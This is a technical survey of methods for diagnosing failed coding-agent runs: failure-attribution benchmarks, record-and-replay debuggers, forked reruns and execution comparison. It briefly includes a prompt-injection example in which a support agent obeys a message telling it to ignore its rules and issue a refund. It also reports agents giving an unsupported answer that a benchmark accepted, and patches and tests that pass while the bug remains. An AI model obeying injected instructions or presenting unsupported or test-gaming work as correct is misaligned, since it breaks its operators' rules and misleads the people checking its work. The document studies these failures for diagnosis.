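*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tests most directly how much the links themselves contribute. In one of its examples, a program correctly reports Braintree and Honolulu as the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A slice from that answer would include both the correct output and the misreading, just as the slice of the twelve-step run included both edits. BLADE therefore also checks whether each step used its sources faithfully.

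In four sets of runs, giving the judging model only the links and the task's requirements changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Adding the checks raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in every set. Guo and colleagues also allowed the final judgement to be based on steps outside the inferred links, which would also be a sensible precaution in a supervisor's tool.

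*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of a trace affects a model's ability to find the step that caused a failure. With the raw log, the model identified the correct step in 46.4% of the shorter runs. Grouping consecutive steps by agent, without adding any information, raised this to 48.8%, and adding links between the groups raised it to 52.0%. The full method reached 55.2%. An older model gained much more from the simple grouping, improving from 20.6% to 48.4%. The idea came from tools that engineers use to browse traces, but the tests included only models, not people.

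*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, as a supervisor often does. It records when one step reads a file that another wrote, and it can also identify an action that the agent should have taken but didn't, which an ordinary slice cannot do. On 50 telecommunications runs with real complaints, it found at least one true cause in 47%. However, on average only about 20% of the steps it identified in a run were causes, so a supervisor would have to check about five steps for each true cause. That percentage was slightly lower than when a model simply read the trace.

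### How often models name the right step

Finding the step or agent that caused a failure is called failure attribution, and it gets harder as runs get longer. On the 58 longer runs in Who&When, BLADE identified the right step 31.0% of the time and adaptive influence graphs 29.3%. SIRCA averaged 26.9% across five models. In these runs, teams of agents did general tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to coding agents.

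Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. They made each one by replaying a successful run up to some step and introducing an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. BLADE's accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure was 80.9%, 65.4% and 56.6% on runs from three different agent systems.

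In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found scores of 58.8% for GPT-4.1, 57.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.3% for o3 on a fourth system, ALFAgent. They also found that introduced errors can leave clues to their location. A simple word-counting classifier that scored each step without reading the others found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95% of the runs from another system. In 310 of the ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

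Results on introduced errors may therefore not carry over to mistakes that agents make on their own. In another collection that Xu and Gao examined, the word-based classifier found 65.7% of introduced errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of introduced errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Over the whole collection, both methods found 50.3% of the errors.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends that any method for finding the step that caused a failure at least beat rules that always name the first, middle or last step. A supervisor can make this comparison using a few failures whose causes are already known.

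TRAIL is closer to coding work because its 148 traces include runs on real GitHub issues. Its annotators marked every error they found, 841 in all, not just the decisive one. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, May 2026) reports how often the steps GPT-5.4 flagged contained a marked error. When the model read an entire trace at once, the figure was 29% for research tasks and 7% for GitHub tasks. When the paper's system had the model assess steps separately, the figures were 82% and 86%.

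That is a large gain from changing only how the model reads the trace. Long GitHub traces seem to be the main problem, as 22.6% of them didn't fit into GPT-5.4's input and don't count in its score. But these percentages cover only the steps a system flagged, so they don't show how many errors it missed. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, the company that makes the system. A supervisor who receives a correct list of ten errors still has to work out which led to the bad result.

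### Tests with people

It is still unclear whether slices of agent runs help human supervisors. Guo and colleagues collected no data from people, and the main results for STRACE, adaptive influence graphs and SIRCA are about how well an agent performed or how often a model named the labelled step. The Whyline's success is a reason to try such tools on people, but its answers followed real dependences, while a supervisor reading an agent slice would be relying on inferred ones.

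The closest evidence from tests with people is about written explanations of failures. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested reports generated from the trace, which combine a diagram of the run, an explanation and suggested fixes. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each looked at three coding-agent failures. They saw one as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as a generated report.

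| | Raw trace | Chatbot explanation | Generated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: accuracy on the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Non-technical: accuracy on the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

These differences are large, and the comparison with a chatbot is useful because many developers would try that first. But each person saw only one failure in each form, so differences between the failures could have greatly affected the results. The failures were also simple ones from short programming exercises. In 18 of the 32 that Joshi collected, the agent had used up its allowed attempts without making progress, a cause that a report can state in one sentence. A run like the twelve-step example, where the test passes and the question is which edit was responsible, is much harder to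 explain.

The developers' confidence also rose, from 3.2 out of 7 with the raw trace to 6.1 with the report, but this helps only if the report is right. The classifier that supplied each report's failure category got 6 of the 32 wrong, and the results don't show how developers did when the explanation was mistaken.

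## Replaying a run

In the price-import example, a slice narrowed twelve steps to two edits and a test, but it could not show which edit made the test pass. A supervisor can find out by taking the files from the run's snapshots and running the test on each combination of old and new versions.

| Parser | Test data | With version A | With version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Fails | Fails |
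| New | Old | Passes | Crashes |
| Old | New | Passes | Passes |
| New | New | Passes | Passes |

With version B, undoing the edit to the test data exposes the broken parser immediately. Version A is easier to misread because undoing either edit alone leaves the test passing. Someone who tries them one at a time could conclude that neither edit mattered, when each was enough by itself to make the test pass.

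One run per combination is enough because this parser and this test always give the same result for the same files. Finding out why the agent edited the test data is much harder. The model might choose differently if sent the same prompt again, so one repeat proves very little.

### Three meanings of "replay"

People use the word for three activities that provide different kinds of evidence:

- **Viewing a recording.** A person steps through saved events and nothing executes. This can establish what the recorder saved, but nothing about what it left out.
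- **Re-executing with recorded answers.** The software runs again, but a tool supplies the saved model replies, command outputs and network responses. This can show how the software got from those answers to its result, including values that nobody logged.
- **Running afresh from a chosen step.** Someone restores a snapshot and lets the model and its tools continue live, which creates a fork. One fork can show that a different outcome was possible, and many can show how often it happens.

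For the shop run, a viewer shows that the agent searched, edited and tested. Re-executing the harness with the saved replies could reveal a fault in how the harness carried out the edit. Forking the run repeatedly from just after the search could show how often the agent opens `customers.py`. Below, "replay" alone means re-executing with saved replies.

### How rr replays a program

A processor that gets the same instructions and the same data nearly always does the same thing. A recorder can therefore save only what might differ next time and recompute everything else. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free Linux debugger that works this way and began at Mozilla.

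rr treats everything outside the program as a source of input. While recording, it saves the result of every system call, which is a request to the operating system, for example to read a file. It also saves the exact moment of every interruption, because one that arrives a few instructions later could change the result. To find that moment again, rr counts how many conditional branches the processor has completed and compares the values in its registers. It runs only one thread at a time, so two threads can't change the same memory in an order that rr missed.

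During replay, the program's own instructions run again. rr skips each system call and puts the recorded result into memory. The program opens no files and contacts no servers, but its variables take the same values as before. A developer can stop anywhere and inspect a variable that nobody logged.

Processors can't run backwards, so debuggers simulate running backwards with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the program's state. To step back, the debugger loads the last checkpoint before the chosen moment and runs forward to that moment. *McFly* (Vilk, Berger and colleagues, 2018) uses this method for web pages and makes a new checkpoint every two seconds by default. rr typically makes one in less than ten milliseconds, because Linux mostly delays copying memory until it changes.

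Recording slows a program down by an amount that depends heavily on what the program does. These are running times relative to normal:

| Task | Recording | Replaying |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 15,200 files | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Testing web forms in Firefox | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Testing the file-sharing program Samba | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| Running a JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Building a large program from source | 7.85 | 11.93 |

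The last row is the most relevant to coding agents, which constantly build and test software. The build started 2,430 processes, most of them very short-lived, and it normally spreads its work over several processor cores, which rr does not allow. Recording everything an agent runs could therefore be slow, so it makes more sense to record one failing command from the delivered code. Running one thread at a time can also hide bugs that depend on timing. In 2017, rr didn't work on ARM processors or with most cloud providers.

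### Saving every change

An omniscient debugger instead saves every assignment and method call, so a person can look up any moment without running the program again. *Debugging Backwards in Time* (Lewis, 2003) describes one for Java that can list every value a variable ever had. Selecting a value takes the whole display to the moment it was assigned. With a similar tool for the shop's Python code, a supervisor could select the missing discount and arrive at line 31.

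This convenience takes a lot of time and memory. Lewis's examples ran 7 to 300 times slower than normal, and the debugger could hold about 10 million events, which a program could produce in 20 seconds. Computers have far more memory now, but a long execution can still produce more events than this kind of recorder can hold. Lewis suggests discarding old events, recording for a shorter time, or leaving out trusted code such as libraries.

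A recorder that skips library code leaves gaps in its recording. Suppose the shop stores a discount in a list and reads it back later. Library code does the storing, so the recorder can't connect the two events. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (Pei, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents RecovSlicing, which uses a language model to infer the missing link. It first creates a tiny program from the relevant code, records it completely and gives the model that recording as an example.

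Pei and colleagues added RecovSlicing to an automated debugger that compares recordings of a working version and a faulty one. On 489 real Java bugs, the debugger then found a path back to the root cause in 89% of cases, up from 73%. These figures are for automated debugging, and nobody used the tool to find a bug. In three other sets of tests, 80% to 98% of the links RecovSlicing inferred were correct. Because some inferred links are wrong, a trace viewer should draw them differently from recorded ones.

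### Whether recordings help people

Evidence from user studies is limited. Lewis ran several studies with two to eight participants, who had a half-hour introduction and then debugged a simplified version of a real bug. Everyone found the bug's source within 15 minutes, while the original programmer had needed over an hour with ordinary tools. But no comparison group used an ordinary debugger, and simplifying the bug may have made it easier to find.

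Timelapse, a tool for web pages, records inputs such as clicks and network responses and lets a developer jump to any point in the recording. *Interactive record/replay for web application debugging* (Burg, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) reports a small evaluation in which Timelapse helped participants reproduce faulty behaviour faster, but did not make them significantly faster or more successful at the larger tasks. With a recording, a developer doesn't have to keep triggering the bug, but still has to work out where in the recording to look.

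The Whyline, which lets people ask questions about a recording, showed a much clearer benefit in its own experiment. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that someone building a replay tool for supervisors should put at least as much effort into helping them ask questions as into the controls for moving through the recording.

### What changes with an agent

In a typical coding agent, the model runs on another company's servers. A replay tool treats the model's replies as recorded inputs, like the contents of a file. This becomes difficult when a fork sends the model a new request, because the recording has no reply to it.

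The temperature setting controls how much a model's replies vary. Hosted models can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software is supposed to choose the most likely token every time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can decide a near-tie between two tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

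Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much this variation matters over whole runs. They repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks, three times each at temperature zero. For 39 of the 54, at least one repeat failed. Outside services can also respond differently. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the repeated one for exceeding its request limit.

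If an agent fails and then succeeds after someone adjusts its instructions, the adjustment may therefore not have caused the success. In another of their cases, the agents had to find out how often New Year's Eve was snowy in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the pages they read didn't contain the data. In a rerun with no changes, the agents still lacked the data but answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted. They acknowledged in the answer that they had relied on general historical patterns.

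To keep the earlier part of a run fixed, Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which replays a run up to a chosen step and then continues live. The replayed part is reliable under four conditions:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
2. The harness always does the same thing when it has the same state and receives the same answers.
3. The recording contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run's state.
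4. SymTrace supplies a recorded answer only after checking that the new request matches the old one in content and position, and it stops at the first mismatch.

Returning a recorded output does not repeat the action that produced it. If SymTrace returned the recorded empty output of the shop agent's editing command, `pricing.py` would stay unchanged, and a fork from that point would start with the wrong file. The supervisor also has to restore the file snapshot or rerun the command.

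SymTrace reproduced the same failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for restarting the whole task. The gain is modest partly because most of these failures happened early. In 71% of cases, SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded events, and the gain in those cases was about 10 percentage points. With nine or more reusable events, the gain was about 26 points. Long coding runs usually have far more events to reuse, so they might benefit more, but none of these tests involved coding. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check found occasional mistakes.

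### Testing a repaired tool against an old run

Replay can also test a change to the harness. At each call to a model or tool, Chronicle can either return the recorded answer or run the current code. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. In one of their examples, the request is to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test supplies the model's recorded request, runs the repaired tool live and checks that it blocks the order. If the test also used the tool's recorded answer, it would always get the old result and couldn't show whether the repair worked.

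The same method would suit the RepairAgent fault described earlier, in which edits never reached the code. A developer could supply the recorded edit request, run the repaired editing tool on a copy of the project, and check that the file changes. *Reverb* (Netravali and Mickens, 2019) offers something similar for web applications. A developer can replay to a point, change code or data, and continue with the remaining recorded inputs.

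Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to their repaired tools to see which the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, including every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because each recording covers only one input. The six incidents were three-step examples with simulated models, so the results show that the method works but not how often it would catch faults in practice.

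### Checking that a replay matches

A replay can match the original in one respect and differ in another. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps that agents operate by writing code. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an older collection twice, without calling a model. In one pass they used the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, and in the other they reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

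| What had to match | Reconstructed settings | Random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

(One replay was too slow to finish, so its final state is unknown.)

Most of the mismatches in the first row look harmless. In 25 runs, the first difference was in printed text about when a login token would expire, and 24 of these still ended with the same database changes and verdict. But a live agent reads what a program prints and might react to the difference, so ignoring differences in printed text is safer when no model is involved.

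Replays can differ even when they pass every check in the table. After both reconstructions of one run passed, Liu and Lu made the same password-reset request in each. The responses matched, but the stored reset codes differed because the random-number generators were at different positions. In another test on that run, a program logged out and then tried an earlier login token. The token still worked in one reconstruction, where the program used it to add a playlist, but failed in the other.

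Comparing several restored copies with each other doesn't solve this problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states at 20%. Every copy had started from the same wrong position in the random sequence. Saving and restoring that position removed all the differences. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

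A snapshot of a coding agent's files may leave out a running server, a database on another machine or the system clock. Before relying on a run forked from the snapshot, a supervisor can restore it, repeat the next few recorded commands and compare the results with the original log. The supervisor can probably ignore differences in timestamps, but not in test results.

### Changing one step

Causal Agent Replay uses forks to estimate which step caused a failure. It keeps the recorded steps before a chosen step, has the same model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the failure occurs. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

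In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Rerunning from the lookup may change the outcome even though the lookup was harmless, because the agent also makes the refund decision again. Shah therefore chooses the latest step from which a rerun still makes a clear difference to the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. With too few reruns, though, a real effect at a late step may be too uncertain to count, and the method will then select an earlier step.

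Changing one step at a time can also mislead when steps act together, as the price-import example showed. The tool calculates Shapley values for such cases, averaging a step's contribution over many combinations of the other steps. In a constructed example where the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about zero. Shah validated the method only on constructed examples with known causes, and the demonstrations used simulated tools.

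### What ten re-runs can settle

Suppose a supervisor suspects that the shop agent missed the second bug because it never opened `customers.py`. The supervisor restores the snapshot taken after the search and starts ten forks with the history unchanged. Ten more get the same history with the full contents of `customers.py` added to the search result. At the end of each fork, a test loads a customer with a zero discount and checks the price of an 80-dollar order. The invented results look like this:

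| History | Wrong price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40% to 89% |
| With `customers.py` added | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11% to 60% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, as Shah does for failure rates. Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

```
p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
------------------------------------------
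                1 + z²/n
```

For the unchanged history, p is 0.7 and n is 10, which gives 0.64 ± 0.25.

The failure rate fell from 70% to 30%, but the 95% interval for that fall, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −3 to 67 percentage points, so the added file might have made a huge difference or none. If it made none, ten failures would still split at least this unevenly between the groups about 18% of the time. With an eight-to-two split, that figure would have been only 2%, so the conclusion depends on how two of the twenty forks turned out. With 50 forks in each group and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 55 points.

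Ten successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. The Wilson interval for the failure rate after no failures in ten runs extends to 28%, so an agent that fails a quarter of the time could still produce such a streak.

Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about the reason for it. Adding the file also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to customer data. Among the controls that Pakhomov and Nijkamp list is harmless text of the same length, which would help separate the effect of the file's contents from the effect of extra text. (ReplayRCA, covered in a later section, compares changed actions with the original ones to score diagnoses.)

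Running twenty forks is too much work for most single bugs, especially when one recorded execution of the shop's own code leads straight to line 31. It is easier to justify when the same failure keeps recurring and the supervisor wants to know whether changing the agent's standing instructions would prevent it.

### Choosing which steps to re-run

Forking each step of a 300-step run ten times would take 3,000 continuations. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which events matter most without replaying the run. Their tool, BranchPoint, scores each event using 13 features, including its connections to other events, how new its content is and signs of uncertainty. They trained it on measurements of how much the rest of a run changed when it was replayed with one event removed.

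The test data covered 37 families of traces with 163,815 events. The main measure was recall at five, the share of the five most influential events that appeared among a method's five choices. BranchPoint scored 0.93 on families not in its training data, compared with 0.73 for a simpler version. Choosing at random scored 0.45. Choosing the last five events scored 0.29, which suggests that people who investigate a failure by reading just the end of the log may miss most of the influential events.

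The random score also suggests that these traces contained few candidate events. Five random choices would find 45% of the right events if there were about eleven candidates, but a long coding run may have hundreds. Most of the traces came from adapted datasets of questions, summaries and short programs, and the replays had no random variation. When Cha and colleagues applied the same approach to Who&When, it picked the decisive step in 37% of the shorter runs and 24% of the longer ones.

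Like the RecovSlicing results, these figures measure automated debugging. They don't show whether a supervisor given BranchPoint's five choices would understand a failure sooner or judge a run more accurately. A supervisor without such a tool could start by forking the run just before the first edit, when the agent has gathered some information but hasn't yet committed to a fix. In the shop run, line 31 was already in the search result at that point, and the agent had not yet settled on line 12.

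## Checking delivered code by watching it execute

A supervisor can check the delivered code without knowing why the agent wrote it, by running it and comparing it with the version it replaced. Passing tests is not enough to show that a change is correct, even when experienced people made it. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues gave 12 practitioners, 11 of them professional software engineers, 27 real errors from the file-search program `find` and the text-search program `grep`. Each error came with a bug report and a test that failed because of it. The practitioners submitted 290 patches, and 282 of them passed the test, but two researchers reviewed the patches and found that 100 of those 282 (35%) were wrong.

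Of the 108 wrong patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the problem and 19 hid the symptom. The other seven changed something they should have left alone, such as another project's library.

One of the errors shows how a partial fix can pass a test. The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, and `+2` should list older ones. The faulty version ignored the sign and listed files exactly two days old. It read the sign twice, but the first read moved the position in the text past the sign, so the second got only the number. One wrong patch moved the position back only after a minus sign. The patch passed because the test used only `-2`, but `+2` stayed broken, although the bug report mentioned both.

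A dozen people wrote these patches, so the 35% is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong. But a test that leaves out `+2` will miss this fault whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

### Comparing the old and new versions

For an unfamiliar change, a supervisor can do the following:

1. Pick a behaviour that the task promised, using the original request and not the agent's tests.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same input. The snapshots from the start and end of the run supply both versions.
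3. Compare the two executions and find the first place where they diverge.
4. Inspect the values there and follow them to the result.

In the shop, the request was that customers with a zero discount pay full price. The supervisor loads such a customer from the database and charges for an 80-dollar order:

| Value | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| `row['discount']` | 0 | 0 |
| `discount` after line 31 | None | None |
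| `rate` | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Price charged | 72.00 | 72.00 |

The executions never diverge, so the agent's fix has no effect on this order. The second row shows where the zero disappears.

It also makes sense to try an input whose result should stay the same, such as a customer with a 5% discount. If the result changes, the patch may have introduced a regression, as more than half of the practitioners' wrong patches did.

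### A test that passes for the wrong reason

Suppose the supervisor asks the agent for a test that loads a customer, and the agent writes this:

```
def test_zero_discount():
    save_customer(id=99, discount=0)
    customer = load_customer(id=99)
    assert total(80.00, customer.discount) == 80.00
```

The test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, which is usually good evidence for a fix. But suppose the shop also keeps recently saved customers in memory. The program trace of the passing test then looks like this:

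```
save_customer(id=99, discount=0)
load_customer(id=99)
    found in memory: Customer(discount=0)
total(price=80.00, discount=0)
    rate = 0
    return 80.00
```

Line 31 is missing from the trace. The program found the customer record it had just saved still in memory and never read the database row. A returning customer whose record is no longer in memory still gets the wrong price. The test would fail if it cleared the memory between saving and loading.

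### How Varviz compares executions

Some practitioners in the `find` and `grep` study compared executions by hand. They changed the failing test until it passed, then looked at how the program's values differed between the two runs. This gets difficult with longer traces. If one execution goes around a loop an extra time, the rest of its trace moves down, and a simple line-by-line comparison shows differences from there on.

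*Understanding Differences among Executions with Variational Traces* (Meinicke, Wong and colleagues, 2018) compares executions in four stages: recording each execution, aligning corresponding steps, merging the traces into one, and removing whatever is the same in all of them. Its example program has two settings, `flag` and `ipv4`, which give four possible executions. A variable called `err` starts out empty, and the program sets it to −1 only if `flag` is on. With `flag` off and `ipv4` on, the program tries to use the empty variable and crashes. The reduced trace leaves out the line that creates `err`, because that line does the same thing in every execution. It keeps the assignment of −1, the decisions that depend on the settings, and the crash, each labelled with the settings under which it happens.

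A program with n on/off settings has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so ten settings could require 1,024 separate executions. Varviz, which Meinicke and colleagues built for Java, runs all the combinations together. It executes shared steps once, splits the execution only where the settings make a difference, and stores each differing value with the settings it belongs to, so the steps are already aligned across combinations. Varviz handled 141 settings of Checkstyle in three and a half minutes, but the trace had 290,477 statements. Limiting the trace to one setting at a time reduced it to about 2,000 statements on average.

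### The Varviz experiment

Ten people at Carnegie Mellon University, eight of them undergraduates, worked on two faults for up to 30 minutes each. Five used Varviz and five used Eclipse's standard debugger. The first fault was in a simulated elevator that sometimes changed direction while calls were still waiting ahead of it. Participants had to find which settings caused this and explain how. The second was the NanoXML bug from Parnin and Orso's study, which participants also had to fix. They received two similar files, only one of which the program could read.

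| | Varviz | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator: average time | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Elevator: solved | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| NanoXML: average time | 9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| NanoXML: solved | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The difference in time is unlikely to be luck, even with such small groups. On the elevator task, the slowest Varviz user finished more than five minutes sooner than the fastest debugger user. If the tools were equally good, two groups of five would separate this completely less than 1% of the time. The difference in success rates is less certain, because all three failures on the elevator task would fall in the same group by chance about 17% of the time.

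Varviz users had much less to read. The elevator program executed 5,688 instructions, and its reduced trace had 12 entries. NanoXML executed 42,138 instructions, and its reduced trace had 21. Debugger users spent more time in unrelated code, and their breakpoints kept stopping the program too early because both programs repeat the same code many times.

Part of Varviz's advantage on the elevator task came from displaying the settings that caused the failure, while debugger users had to change settings and rerun the program to find them. Meinicke and colleagues acknowledge that a basic script could have supplied those settings. The comparison group also had no trace, which was a weakness of the Extravis experiment too.

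Both programs were also small, at 259 and about 1,000 lines, and Varviz is too slow for large industrial software. More importantly for a supervisor, it compares runs of one program under different inputs or settings, not runs of two versions of the program. For a small edit, a developer could get around this by keeping both versions of a line and choosing between them with a setting, but that would be impractical for a change to forty files.

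### Tools that compare two versions

*Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (Etemadi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes Collector-Sahab, a tool that runs one test on both the old and new code and records the variables at each unchanged line of the edited method. The tool then annotates the diff, the usual display of removed and added lines, with the first value that occurred in only one version. For example, a reviewer may see that `j` was 27 only in the old version and 24 only in the new one.

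Some values, such as random numbers, change every time a program runs. Collector-Sahab can therefore run each version three times and keep only the values that appear in all three. It also ignores file paths.

Collector-Sahab found a difference for 555 of 584 patches (95%) written by automatic repair tools. Etemadi and colleagues also tried it on 50 recent ordinary commits from ten projects, choosing only commits with a test that ran the changed code, and it could process 48. It found no difference in 18 of these and only random differences in another 13. So for nearly two-thirds of the commits it processed, the test ran the new code without revealing a repeatable change in the method's values. Some of these commits may not have been meant to change any values, but if a bug fix gives this result, a supervisor should look for a better input.

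Four people from industry and four students rated the augmented diffs. The median usefulness score was 3.3 out of 5 for the industry group and 2.3 for the students. The study did not measure whether the extra values helped them judge a change.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Show Me Why It's Correct*. They asked 28 programmers, most of them students, to pick the correct repair from 7 to 33 machine-written patches that all passed the tests. Their tool, iFix, groups similar patches and shows a table of run-time values, with one column for the faulty code and one for each patch.

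One of the bugs was in a statistical function that multiplies two sample sizes, both 1,500 in the failing test. The function then multiplied the product by 3,001, which gave a number too large for Java's ordinary integer type. The number wrapped around to a negative value, and the function tried to take its square root. The correct patch stores the first product in a type with a larger range. Another patch replaced `n1 * n2` with `n1 * 2 * 2`, which is 6,000. This avoids the overflow, and the test passes because it only checks that the resulting probability is above 0.1. The function returns 2, which is impossible for a probability and easy to notice in a table of values.

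Each participant worked on three of four bugs, one with each method, and had 20 minutes per bug:

| | iFix | Earlier filtering tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct patch | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Average time in minutes | 7.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Felt confident in the choice | 21 of 28 | 10 of 28 | 7 of 28 |

People working by hand could use a debugger, and nine did. With iFix, 27 of the 28 never opened it.

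This task is closer to supervision than the Varviz tasks because the participants were judging code that a machine had written. But they always had a correct patch to choose from, while a supervisor usually gets one patch and has to decide whether it is correct. Grouping similar patches may also account for some of the benefit. Judging a single patch could be considerably harder. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Eladawy and colleagues in which a wrong patch that passed the tests cut people's success rate by 65%, compared with debugging without any patch.

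### Showing every line in the order it ran

All of these comparisons require someone to choose an input, which is difficult for a supervisor who has no idea what might be wrong. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel argue that ordinary debuggers have a similar weakness. A programmer can set a breakpoint to test whether `discount` is `None` at line 12, but only if they already suspect it. If a program doesn't finish, it may be stuck in a loop, waiting for a server or doing a slow calculation, and the programmer has to guess which before deciding where to look.

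The proposed tracer lists every line in the order the program executed it, with the values it used. A conventional debugger shows the code as the programmer wrote it, so following a call often means moving to another file and remembering what came before. In a trace of the shop's code, the line that turns 0 into `None` appears just above the pricing calculation, even though the two are in different files. A reader could notice the change without suspecting it first. This fits Alaboudi and LaToza's finding that programmers without help form few hypotheses, most of them wrong.

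Full traces grow quickly, so the tool suits programs of up to a few thousand lines that run for seconds. That would cover one test of the shop but not a day of orders. So far Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel have a mockup of the full interface and some student prototypes, but they have not tested whether the tool helps people. Python programmers can already get a plain-text trace with values from snoop, a free library.

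*SpaceTime Programming* (Doderlein, Khelladi and colleagues, 2026) combines time-travel debugging with the ability to change the code, much as Reverb does for web applications. Its Python library records a program's variables, code and outside inputs, such as key presses and random numbers. The developer selects part of the recording, edits the program and replays that part with the recorded inputs, then compares the old and new executions step by step.

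In one example from Doderlein and colleagues, the score in a simple game overlaps another part of the screen once it reaches two digits. After each edit, the developer can restart from just before the tenth point instead of playing the game again. Recorded inputs become less useful when an edit changes the situation the player was responding to. If the developer makes the bird in the game fall faster, for example, a real player would press the keys at different times. Recording made the test suites of five real projects take 35% to 150% longer. They left evaluating usability to future work.

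Live programming tools show run-time values beside the source code and update them as the programmer edits. In Babylonian/S, a programmer attaches a probe to an expression and sees every value it takes during a chosen example. A probe on line 31 would display `None` for the customer with a zero discount. But a list of values doesn't show which calls produced them or, when there are several probes, in what order. *Integrating a Cross-Cutting Perspective on Run-Time Behavior into a Live Programming Environment* (Rein, Flach and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a tree of calls, so the programmer can select a value to find the calls that produced it. Seven graduate students tried it on debugging tasks and found it useful for debugging, understanding code and navigation. The study had no comparison group, so it didn't measure how much the tool helped.

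### Colouring code by the edit that introduced it

FlightRecorder, by Dick, Bliem and colleagues (2026) at Saarland University, shows how the delivered code was built up. It works with GitHub Copilot, saving snapshots of the files as the agent edits them, then colours each character by the edit that introduced it. Pointing at a passage shows the time and type of the edit. In one function, the colours showed that the agent wrote the core first and added optional parameters in two later edits.

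Dick and colleagues suggest that reviewers could look more closely at code the agent revised repeatedly. This might help them decide where to spend limited attention, especially as scrutiny in code review is falling (see a later section). But the study only tested whether the tool records useful data. Eighteen students worked for an hour, alone or in pairs, and 16 produced valid recordings. Nobody tested whether the colours helped anyone understand or review code.

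The view can also miss edits that an agent makes through the command line, as happened with one participant. The shop agent changed line 12 with a shell command, so the view might miss that edit. Even if the view recorded every edit, it would mark line 12 but not line 31, because the remaining bug is in code the agent never edited.

### When to use another kind of check

A program trace covers one execution, so a supervisor should still run the project's full test suite to look for regressions. Tests are also better than traces for checking anything that must keep working after future changes. When a comparison exposes a fault, the input that triggered it can become a new test.

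Static analysis examines code without running it, which makes it better at finding mistakes that could occur in many places or on paths no test reaches. In the shop's code, a rule that flags `or` wherever a number might be zero would have found both faulty lines at once. It would probably also have flagged harmless lines, which a trace could help distinguish from the faulty ones.

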